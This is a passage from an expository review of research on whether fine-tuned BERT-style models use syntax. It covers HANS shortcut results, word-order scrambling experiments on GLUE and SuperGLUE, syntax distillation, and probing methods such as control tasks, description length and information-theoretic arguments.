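| BERT-medium | 42 | 80.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 84.0 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 86.5 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 84.2 | 66.6 | 69.2 |

Size can't be the whole explanation, because ALBERT-base, which reuses the same parameters in several layers, beat BERT-medium with about a quarter of the parameters, and RoBERTa-base matched BERT-large with about a third. Training details also matter, since BERT-base scored 15 points higher with one program than with the other, although its MNLI accuracy hardly changed. Longer fine-tuning also helped, possibly because the few MNLI pairs that contradict the rules take longer to learn.

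These averages can hide a remaining bias toward answering "entailment", because a model that always gives that answer scores 50%. If RoBERTa-large got 98% of the entailment pairs right, as the first BERT tested on HANS roughly did, its overall score of 82% would mean it got about 66% of the non-entailment pairs right.

Most of the fixes that Bhargava and colleagues tried did not work. Encoding the premise and hypothesis separately, so that the network could not match their words directly, left HANS scores near chance and lowered MNLI scores. They also tried training small added layers while leaving BERT's own weights unchanged, in case ordinary fine-tuning was damaging its knowledge of language. HANS scores were lower than with ordinary fine-tuning for both sizes of BERT and of RoBERTa, though each result came from a single run. If damage to the weights were the main cause of the failure,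 this method should have helped.

Training on selected hard examples gave mixed results. RoBERTa-large did well on both datasets after training on about a quarter of MNLI, but lost its gain on HANS after another 13%. BERT-base showed no such gain at any stage.

Bhargava and colleagues also took pairs on which fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence and introduced random spelling errors into 30% of the content words. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailment pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions. The models answered "entailment" more often, even though the errors reduced the number of matching words. A model may therefore still default to one answer when it detects no better cue.

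### Scores from 2025 and 2026

BERT-base still does poorly on HANS after standard fine-tuning. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report an average accuracy of 52% on HANS over ten runs, compared with 84% on MNLI. Their models labeled 95% of HANS pairs "entailment". Ravuru and Srivastava also got 52% from BERT-base, but 74% from RoBERTa-base.

Ravuru and Srivastava raised these scores to 65% and 79% with a method called product of experts. A small model learns to predict the label from the shortcuts alone, and training combines its predictions with the main model's. The main model then improves little by repeating what the shortcuts already predict, so training favors learning something else. BERT's MNLI accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points, but its HANS score varied considerably between runs.

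Removing one shortcut can make a model wrong on examples it used to get right. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to show why. Two shortcuts sometimes point to opposite answers and cancel out, so removing one leaves the other free to cause errors.

Large language models can attempt HANS from written instructions, without fine-tuning on MNLI, but size alone has not always helped. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that its 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% without examples and 73.2% with several examples in its instructions. Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller and newer model, scored 52.3% even with examples in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. GPT-4o scored 82% without examples in Min and colleagues' tests, about the same as Bhargava and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa-large.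 GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. *Lost in Inference* (2024) points out that researchers rarely use inference benchmarks to evaluate large language models.

A higher HANS score doesn't always mean better reasoning. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of each sentence's meaning along with its text, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made GPT-4o more likely to reject conclusions, whether or not they followed. This helps on HANS, where the usual error is accepting conclusions that don't follow, but hurts on ordinary sentence pairs like those in MNLI. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found that shortcuts in MNLI itself still help newer systems, including both large language models and fine-tuned encoders.

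## Whether language-understanding tasks need word order or parse trees

HANS targets three shortcuts. A more general way to test whether fine-tuned models depend on syntax is to change how much syntactic information they get and see whether their scores change. Experimenters can remove syntactic information by scrambling the words in the test sentences or the training text, or add it by training BERT on parse trees.

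Most of these experiments use GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of English datasets released in 2018. MNLI and the much smaller RTE test inference. In the other tasks, a model predicts whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing, how similar two sentences are (STS-B), the sentiment of a film review (SST-2), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). RoBERTa passed the human baseline on GLUE in July 2019, so it mattered whether a high score required any grammar.

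### Scrambled test sentences

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on six GLUE tasks with two possible answers. For each model, they kept only test examples that it had classified correctly, with equal numbers of both answers, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and guessing gives 50%. If p is the accuracy after shuffling, their word-order sensitivity score is

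s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50)

The score is 0 if shuffling changes nothing and 1 if accuracy falls to chance. The table shows averages over the three models. For the last column, Pham and colleagues swapped only two nouns, which leaves a grammatical sentence that often means something else.

| Task | Accuracy after shuffling (%) | Sensitivity | Accuracy after swapping two nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
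| CoLA (grammaticality) | 50.7 | 0.99 | 71.8 |
| RTE (inference) | 75.7 | 0.49 | 85.9 |
| QQP (same question) | 83.2 | 0.34 | 86.9 |
| MRPC (same meaning) | 83.9 | 0.32 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 84.0 | 0.32 | 97.8 |
| QNLI (question and answer) | 89.4 | 0.21 | 94.3 |

Outside CoLA, the models kept 75% to 90% of their correct answers. This makes them look less sensitive to word order than they are, because a model that answered "no" to every scrambled pair would still keep half of them. On RTE, for example, a model would score 75.7% if it kept all its "no" answers and only about half of its "yes" answers.

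On CoLA, the models' accuracy fell to chance because they classified most of the scrambled sentences as unacceptable. This was correct, but the scoring still used the original labels. Fine-tuned models can therefore detect scrambling when the task is about grammar.

Pham and colleagues also examined what the models use instead of word order. In sentiment analysis, they often rely on a single word. When the most influential word in a review was positive, such as "thrilling", the review was always positive, and when that word was negative, the review was negative 94% of the time. On QNLI, 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads matched similar words in the question and the passage, regardless of position. Disabling those heads cut accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%.

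Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, got similar results when they sorted a sentence's words alphabetically, reversed them, or shuffled them so that no two original neighbours stayed together. Across five datasets, RoBERTa-base gave the same answer as it had for the original text in 75% to 88% of cases. They also built MNLI pairs in which the hypothesis was the premise's words in alphabetical order. RoBERTa labelled 90.5% of these "entailment", as the lexical overlap rule predicts.

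Crowd workers judged about 95% of the reordered texts meaningless. Gupta and colleagues also asked workers to do the inference task on altered pairs. The workers chose the original label in 35% of cases, compared with 77% for intact pairs. But many of the altered pairs had words deleted or replaced, so the 35% doesn't measure how well people do the task when only the word order changes.

### One success in a hundred

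In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) scrambled both sentences of each inference pair so that no word kept its original position. One MNLI premise, "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants", entails the hypothesis "There are boats close to bars and restaurants". RoBERTa-large still labeled the pair as entailment when the premise was scrambled to "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily" and the hypothesis to "bars restaurants are There and to close boats".

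They made 100 scrambled versions of each pair. For 98.7% of the MNLI pairs, RoBERTa-large gave the correct label to at least one version, although its accuracy on the intact pairs was only 90.6%. The 98.7% is their best-known result, but it isn't very informative, because a program guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

More informatively, RoBERTa correctly labeled 70.7% of the scrambled versions of pairs it had got right when intact. For pairs it had got wrong, the figure was 38.3%. A model that ignored word order completely would score 100% and 0%, so RoBERTa was using it to some extent. InferSent, an older model without BERT-style pre-training, came closer to ignoring it, at 84.2% and 35.9%.

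Sinha and colleagues also checked whether the accepted versions preserved some of the original order. RoBERTa and similar models were more likely to accept versions that kept pairs of neighbouring words together, but they still accepted about 66% of those with the fewest surviving pairs. The models were also more likely to accept versions in which words had neighbours of a familiar type, such as a noun after an article. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models may partly reconstruct the sentence from learned patterns of which words go together.

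Two experts in inference labelled 200 scrambled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. These scores aren't comparable with RoBERTa's, because Sinha and colleagues chose only pairs that RoBERTa got right. But they show that scrambled pairs are hard for people, even specialists.

### Pre-training on scrambled text

All these models had learned from text in normal order and were given scrambled sentences only afterwards. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* scrambled the pre-training text itself. The researchers trained RoBERTa-base from scratch on books and Wikipedia after moving every word to a new position within its sentence. In other versions, they kept some runs of two, three or four words together. They then fine-tuned every model on normal sentences.

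For comparison, they trained a RoBERTa without position vectors on normal text. This model cannot detect word order, even during fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on five GLUE tasks and on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

| Task | Normal text | Shuffled text | Normal text, no position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 |
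| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 | 54.8 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 86.1 | 72.8 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |

The model pre-trained on shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points lower on average than the one pre-trained on normal sentences. When the shuffling kept sequences of four words together, the gap was 1.3 points. On CoLA, the scores varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

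The tasks may still need word order, since the model pretrained on shuffled sentences could learn some from the normal sentences used in fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers also shuffled the fine-tuning sentences and tested the models on normal ones. Accuracy fell only slightly on QQP and QNLI but noticeably on the other tasks, and RTE, CoLA and PAWS seemed to depend on order the most. A model can therefore learn much of the word order it needs for these tasks from fine-tuning alone.

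The researchers then tried to recover dependency trees from the models' vectors. A small neural network used as a probe found the correct parent of 87.0% of words in the Penn Treebank with the normal model and 79.4% with the shuffled one. It found 80.1% with a model pre-trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency. That model's pre-training included no real sentences, so the probe must have learned much of its parsing from its own training on annotated trees.

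The normal and shuffled models differed much more when tested on their own word predictions. On the Wikipedia agreement sentences of Linzen and colleagues, with singular and plural verbs balanced so that guessing scores 50%, the normal model got 91.2% right and the shuffled model 59.0%. On short constructed sentences, the scores were 88.1% and 70.7%. The two were about equal only on nonsense sentences, at 68.7% and 68.1%, with large differences between training runs. Shuffling thus removed most of RoBERTa's ability to make verbs agree in ordinary sentences but lowered its GLUE scores only a little, so GLUE scores, whether high or low, are poor evidence about syntax.

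### Word order that survives shuffling

The shuffled text still contained some of the original order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, noticed that the earlier experiment had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. If "souvenir" becomes three tokens, they stay side by side and in the right order wherever the word is moved. A model can learn from these sequences that neighbouring positions are related, and use this later on normal text.

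To measure what the shuffled model had learned, Ravishankar and colleagues gave it normal sentences without fine-tuning, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the vectors of two words which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model, 71.8% for the shuffled model and 50.2% for the model without position vectors.

Ravishankar and colleagues also trained small models on text shuffled after words had been split into parts, so that the parts of a word no longer stayed together. The position vectors still showed a pattern, though a weaker one. They traced this remaining pattern to sentence length. Short sentences tend to contain different words from long ones, as with "thank" in "thank you", so the words still give some information about where a sentence is likely to end. The pattern disappeared when they drew words at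 random regardless of sentence length, and came back when they drew them from different distributions for short and long sentences.

The shuffled model had therefore learned something about word order, contrary to the earlier description, but what it learned was mostly local. In a further probing test, Ravishankar and colleagues found that its vectors were nearly as useful as the normal model's for finding links between adjacent words, but less so for many longer links. Agreement across an attractor depends on those longer links.

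### Tasks that depend on order

The losses on GLUE could also be small because of the tasks GLUE happens to include. Ravishankar and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor, and on WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles. One puzzle of this type is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To work out that "he" is Sid, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom, and in English that depends on word order. The table shows some of the results, given as accuracy unless marked otherwise.

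| Task | Normal text | Shuffled text | Normal text, no position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ReCoRD (reading comprehension, F1) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| Winograd puzzles in SuperGLUE | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

The shuffled model lost an average of 8.1 points on the tasks that Ravishankar and colleagues classed as sensitive to context, which include all of these except COPA. On WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%, the normal model was 12.9 points above chance and the shuffled model only 5.7. Fine-tuning on normal sentences had largely made up for the missing word order on GLUE, but it did not do so on these tasks.

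WinoGrande and ReCoRD, whose creators had filtered out examples that a model could solve from simple cues, showed some of the largest losses. Ravishankar and colleagues take this as a sign that such filtering forces models to use word order. According to Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021), in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, earlier studies of question answering had also found that shuffling the fine-tuning data lowered BERT's performance, by up to 22%.

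### Chefs and onions

Readers can understand many sentences without word order because the words allow only one sensible reading. Given "chef", "chopped" and "onion", a reader knows who did the chopping. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, argue that ordinary test sentences therefore obscure how BERT uses word order. They study exceptions such as "The onion chopped the chef".

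They trained a probe for each layer of BERT-base to tell from a noun's vector whether it was the subject or the object of its verb. They then separated typical nouns, whose starting vectors already indicated the correct role without any information about the sentence, from atypical ones. For typical nouns, the probes did well at every layer. For atypical nouns, they did badly in the early layers and became accurate only after the middle of the network. An average over all nouns would have hidden this difference, because most nouns are typical.

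The probes could still have inferred a noun's role from the neighbouring words, so Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object in sentences from a treebank. Both versions contain the same words, yet in the higher layers the probes usually identified the roles correctly in both, so BERT's vector for "onion" must depend on the word's position. Approximate word order was not enough. When they shuffled words by at most two places and trained new probes on such sentences, accuracy on atypical nouns fell close to chance.

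The experiment reconciles some of the results on scrambled input. If word meaning usually determines who did what, a model can give mostly the same answers when the words are scrambled and still represent word order when it matters. But the evidence comes from probes, so it shows that BERT encodes the swapped roles, not that a fine-tuned model uses them.

Trees built from attention weights are less sensitive to small changes in word order. Taktasheva and colleagues built such trees from a multilingual BERT for sentences in English, Swedish and Russian. Moving whole clauses or reordering a single phrase, as in "He did not go school to yesterday", hardly changed how well the trees matched the correct ones. Shuffling all the words reduced the match much more.

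### Learning verbs from scrambled speech

Word order may also matter for learning what words mean. A child who hears "Let's see if Granny's home" can't observe an act of seeing, but the clause after "see" is a clue that the verb is about a state of mind. Psychologists call this use of grammar to learn verbs syntactic bootstrapping. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* (Zhu, McCoy and Frank, 2026) tested whether language models do something similar.

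Researchers trained a small version of RoBERTa on about three million sentences that adults had spoken to children. In one altered version of the text, they shuffled the words of each sentence. In another, they kept the word order but replaced the nouns, adjectives, adverbs and other verbs around the main verb with random words of the same part of speech. Shuffling removes most of the syntax but keeps the words that normally appear with a verb, while replacement does the reverse. They then masked the main verb in normal sentences and checked whether it was the model's top guess.

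Both changes lowered accuracy, but shuffling lowered it more. For verbs about mental states, such as "want" and "think", Zhu and colleagues' statistical model implies that replacing the other words cut the odds of a correct guess by about a quarter, and shuffling by about four-fifths. For physical verbs such as "push", the reductions were about a half and four-fifths. Keeping noun phrases such as "your supper" intact during shuffling did not help. A GPT-2 model, tested in a different way, also did worst after training on shuffled text.

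These results seem to contradict the small losses on GLUE, but Zhu and colleagues did not fine-tune their models. A model trained on shuffled text therefore had no chance to learn normal word order before being tested on normal sentences, which may explain part of its disadvantage. They also repeated the experiment with nouns to check whether shuffling simply removes more information overall. Nouns depended more than verbs on the surrounding words, so the amount of information lost does not fully explain the effect of shuffling on verbs.

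### Adding syntax to BERT

To test whether a lack of syntactic knowledge limits BERT's scores, Glavaš and Vulić trained models as parsers before fine-tuning them on other tasks (*Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, 2021). The extra training made little difference, which is why Rogers and colleagues suspected that the tasks don't need BERT's syntax. This result alone could also mean that BERT already had all the syntax the tasks require.

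In *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders*, Kuncoro, Kong and colleagues (2020) added syntax to BERT's pre-training by using a teacher, a language model that builds a phrase-structure tree as it predicts each word. Such models learn grammar well but are too slow to train on as much text as BERT, so BERT learned partly from the original masked words, as usual, and partly by imitating the teacher's probabilities for them.

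The teacher reads in one direction, while BERT sees both sides of the blank. In "The dogs by the window ____ the cat", a teacher that has read only the words before the blank would favour plural verbs, including "bark", which doesn't fit before "the cat". Kuncoro and colleagues trained a second teacher to read from right to left and combined the two:

P(w | left, right) ∝ t(w | left) · r(w | right) / q(w)

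Here t and r are the probabilities from the two teachers, and q is the word's overall frequency. Dividing by q avoids counting a word's frequency twice, which would favor common words. "Chase" scores well because both teachers give it a high probability, while "bark" scores worse because its probability on the right-hand side is low.

The new BERT made 2% to 21% fewer errors than the original on six tasks with structured answers, including parsing, semantic roles and coreference. The gains were larger when there was less training data for the task. On GLUE, it did better on CoLA but slightly worse on the rest. The gains on the structured tasks make it less likely that BERT already had all the syntax it could use, even though improving its syntax didn't help with most of GLUE.

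### Blaming the benchmark or the model

Pham and colleagues mainly blame the benchmark, concluding that a model can do well on many GLUE tasks without working out what the sentences mean. Sinha and colleagues blame the models. They argue that because a scrambled sentence has no meaning, it can't imply anything, and a model with humanlike syntax should therefore answer "neutral" or be unsure. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* leans towards blaming the tasks.

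One of Pham and colleagues' experiments supports their view better than they suggest. They first trained RoBERTa to spot sentences in which two words had been swapped, then fine-tuned it as usual. Its sensitivity to word order rose by half or more on every task and nearly doubled on three. The average change in score on five GLUE tasks ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.0, which they present as an improvement. Such a large increase in sensitivity should have raised scores more if the tasks depended on word order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) helps explain why it didn't. Shuffling lowered scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but most of the loss disappeared when a language model was first used to predict the original order from the words, so word order in these sentences adds little that the words don't already imply.

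Scrambled input alone is weaker evidence against the models, because standard inference models have no label for "this is not a sentence" and are not trained to detect such input. Gupta and colleagues added such a label and trained RoBERTa on altered examples. The model then recognised 97% of the invalid MNLI pairs, while its accuracy on normal pairs fell only from 87.3% to 85.4%. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about scrambled pairs, with no loss of accuracy. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023), training models to flag scrambled text also made them less prone to shortcuts in inference. The insensitivity to word order therefore comes from what fine-tuning rewards rather than from a limit of the network.

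However, recognizing that words are jumbled is easier than using their order to work out meaning. The best evidence against the fine-tuned models comes from sentences that are still grammatical after reordering but mean something else, as in HANS. In one QNLI example, the question is how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions, and the passage gives the dates. When Pham and colleagues swapped the names, so that the question became how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions, RoBERTa was 99% confident that the passage answered it. That is wrong, and an easy benchmark explains only how RoBERTa could score well without learning to avoid this mistake. After noun swaps, 94.3% of QNLI answers stayed the same, but this is not an error rate because some swaps don't change the correct answer.

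## Whether probes find syntax in BERT or supply it themselves

The structural probe recovered almost 60% of tree links even from an untrained LSTM layer. A high score on BERT's vectors is therefore weak evidence that BERT encodes syntax unless researchers can separate BERT's contribution from the probe's.

### Random labels as a test of the probe

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task uses the same words and the same set of labels as a real task, but the answers are random. For part-of-speech labelling, each word in the vocabulary got one of 45 labels at random, so "dog" might always be a verb and "ran" always an adjective. Grammar doesn't help with this, so the probe has to memorise a label for each word. For tree links, each word got one of three random rules: attach to itself, to the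 first word of the sentence, or to the last.

They defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows their results for ELMo's first layer above the input vectors. The linear probe multiplies a word's vector by one matrix, and the bilinear probe uses one matrix to score pairs of words. The other probes are small neural networks with one hidden layer.

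| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Tree links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Tree links, network with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The linear probe scores 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a gap of 26.0 points. The large network is only 0.1 points better on the real ones but more than 20 points better on the random ones, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

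Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that guesses a word's part of speech from the word itself. The same could be true of BERT, where Tenney and colleagues placed part-of-speech labelling lowest in their ordering of tasks by layer.

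The structural probe learns a single matrix, so it resembles the selective probes more than the large networks. But Hewitt and Liang tested neither the structural probe nor BERT, and even the bilinear probe had low selectivity on tree links.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to newer language models. It gives every vector from the same position the same random label to check whether a probe succeeds just by detecting position.

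However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. It tested a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier on the model's vectors. The method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This gap made it the least selective method in the study, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite.

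### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Two probes can reach the same accuracy when one needs far more parameters or training examples than the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in one number. In its setup, two people both have the vectors for a set of words, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. With 45 equally likely labels, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. If both people share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, the label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

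The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total has to include the cost of the probe itself. One way to do this is to send the labels in blocks:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

The first block has t₁ labels, each with K possible values, and the sender transmits it without a probe. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far before each later block. pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the following block. If the vectors make the labels easy to learn, the probe becomes accurate early and the later blocks take few bits to send. A second version of the measure adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's parameters.

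Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two large hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real labels and 91.9% for random ones. The description lengths, by the second version of the measure, were much further apart, at 85 kilobits for real labels and 470 for random ones. On ELMo's input vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random labels still took more bits to describe (267 kilobits, compared with 163 for the real labels). Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the input vectors was higher for the real labels in only two, while description length was shorter for them in all ten.

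They also let training remove unneeded units from the probe. Its two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 with real labels, compared with 272 and 260 with random labels. The probe needed more units for the random labels because it had to memorise them, whereas the real labels follow a simple pattern in ELMo's vectors.

The gap between trained and untrained networks is smaller. When probes had to name the grammatical relation between two linked words, the description length was 158 kilobits with ELMo's input vectors, 103 with random parameters in the layers above them, and 80 with the trained first layer. Training makes the relation easier to learn, but much of the reduction comes from mixing in information from the surrounding words, which the random layers also do.

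### Whether BERT can hold more syntax than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole question of whether BERT's vectors contain syntax. Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) measures how much information BERT's vectors R carry about a grammatical label T. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vectors are known. BERT computes R from the sentence S alone, and processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) cannot be greater than I(T; S). It cannot be smaller either, because two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, which means the sentence can in principle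 be recovered from them. The two quantities must therefore be equal.

BERT's vectors thus contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The same is true of an untrained network, as long as it also gives every sentence different vectors. In this sense, an encrypted book contains as much information as the original, even though nobody can read it without the key.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between a probe that finds structure in the vectors and one that learns the task. They argue that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe, however complex. They also object to selectivity, because memorising words is part of knowing a language and because a lookup table with no learned parameters is the best possible solution to a control task.

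Their argument implies that BERT can contribute only by making syntax easier to extract, and they call on others to define ease of extraction more rigorously. One definition is description length. Another is how much syntax one of BERT's own attention heads could extract, which Pimentel's group measured in 2022 with a probe shaped like an attention head.

Hewitt and Manning's result still shows that pre-training made the trees much easier to extract. In principle, the trees are recoverable from both BERT and the untrained LSTM, but a single linear transformation recovers far more of the links from BERT. A limited probe is the right tool for showing this difference.

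Pimentel and colleagues also used powerful probes in eleven languages to compare a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For part-of-speech labels, BERT did better in only five languages. Some of its estimated gains were negative, which is impossible in theory, so even these probes missed some of the information. For naming the relation between two linked words, BERT did better in every language, but its largest gain, in English, was 12%.

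The 12% figure understates BERT's contribution. In English, the uncertainty about the relation between two linked words is 4.48 bits. The fastText vectors reduce it to 1.00 bit, and BERT's reduce it to 0.45. The 0.55-bit difference is 12% of the total but more than half of what fastText leaves unresolved. The experiment also gave the probe each pair of linked words, so it did not test whether BERT helps find the links, which should depend more on context.

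### Nonsense with its grammar intact

A probe may also find the right tree through meaning. If BERT's vectors reflect that chefs chop and onions get chopped, a probe can link those words without much help from grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed these meaning cues by replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in an English treebank with invented words. Each invented word had the same part of speech and the same kind of ending as the original. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" might become "The glims to the prale are on the sneff", which has the same correct tree.

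They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and tested them on the nonsense sentences. One was the structural probe. The other, the perceptron probe, also predicts distances from a pair of vectors, but it is trained only to get the correct links in the minimum spanning tree, so the distances themselves can be wrong.

With the perceptron probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that combined fastText vectors with BERT's position vectors and so had no information about the other words in the sentence.

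The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the correlation between true and predicted distances, and compared it with a baseline that always predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's correlation dropped to 0.580, just below the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to the next.

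The 20.4 points that BERT kept are good evidence that its vectors contain structural information beyond the meanings of individual words. The invented words have no meaning, and the baseline already has word forms and positions. That leaves context, especially function words such as "to" and "the", and endings such as the plural "-s". Using these to work out how words group together is a large part of syntax.

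But the lead doesn't show that BERT represents whole trees. Local patterns, such as linking an article to the noun after it, would produce many correct links, and UUAS counts an easy link as much as a hard one. UUAS also ignores the links' directions and labels, which makes the task much easier. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without them, but just over a billion when each link has a direction and one of 36 labels.

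The 15.4 points also can't be read as the share of the original score that came from meaning, because the probes had never seen invented words in training and BERT has to build its vectors for such words from unfamiliar combinations of fragments. For this reason, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make no claim about how much syntax BERT knows. They would have preferred to train the probes on nonsense too, but didn't have enough invented words.

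### Properties that the task never needed

A model's vectors can also contain information that is irrelevant to its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained natural language inference models on subsets of MNLI in which one property never varied. In one subset, the main verb of every premise and hypothesis was in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose the answer. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

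For an LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the LSTM was trained instead on an equal amount of ordinary MNLI. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and object. If high accuracy showed that a model relied on tense, the first score should have been much lower.

Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors that the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues instead trained models on all of MNLI from random vectors, probing accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%. But models with random initial vectors still encoded some information about tense when they were trained only on past-tense sentences.

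An artificial task gave the same result without any pre-training. A model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the experimenters inserted an irrelevant "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" from the model's vectors well above chance. It was less successful when the vectors were smaller, which suggests that a model with spare capacity keeps information its task doesn't require.

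None of these models was BERT, but the objection applies directly to fine-tuned BERT. Fine-tuning starts from parameters that already encode a lot of grammar, so a probe that finds syntax afterwards may only be detecting what BERT learned in pre-training. The objection is weaker for the pre-trained network, because knowing the structure of a sentence helps to predict its masked words. This doesn't show that BERT uses the structure to predict them.

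### The choice of grammar and the choice of probe

A probe trained on trees also reflects the decisions of the linguists who designed them. Many probing studies use Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme that links content words directly where it can. In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", UD puts "chased" at the top of the tree and links it to "room". A rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), puts "has" at the top and links "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room".

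Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained structural probes on both UD and SUD in 13 languages and used them to predict directed trees from a multilingual BERT. On average, the UD trees were 3 points more accurate at layer 7, and 4 points more accurate when the probe used a weighted average of the layers. The gap was over 10 points in Italian and Japanese. Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish were exceptions, though in the layers where the probe worked best, there was little preference for SUD either.

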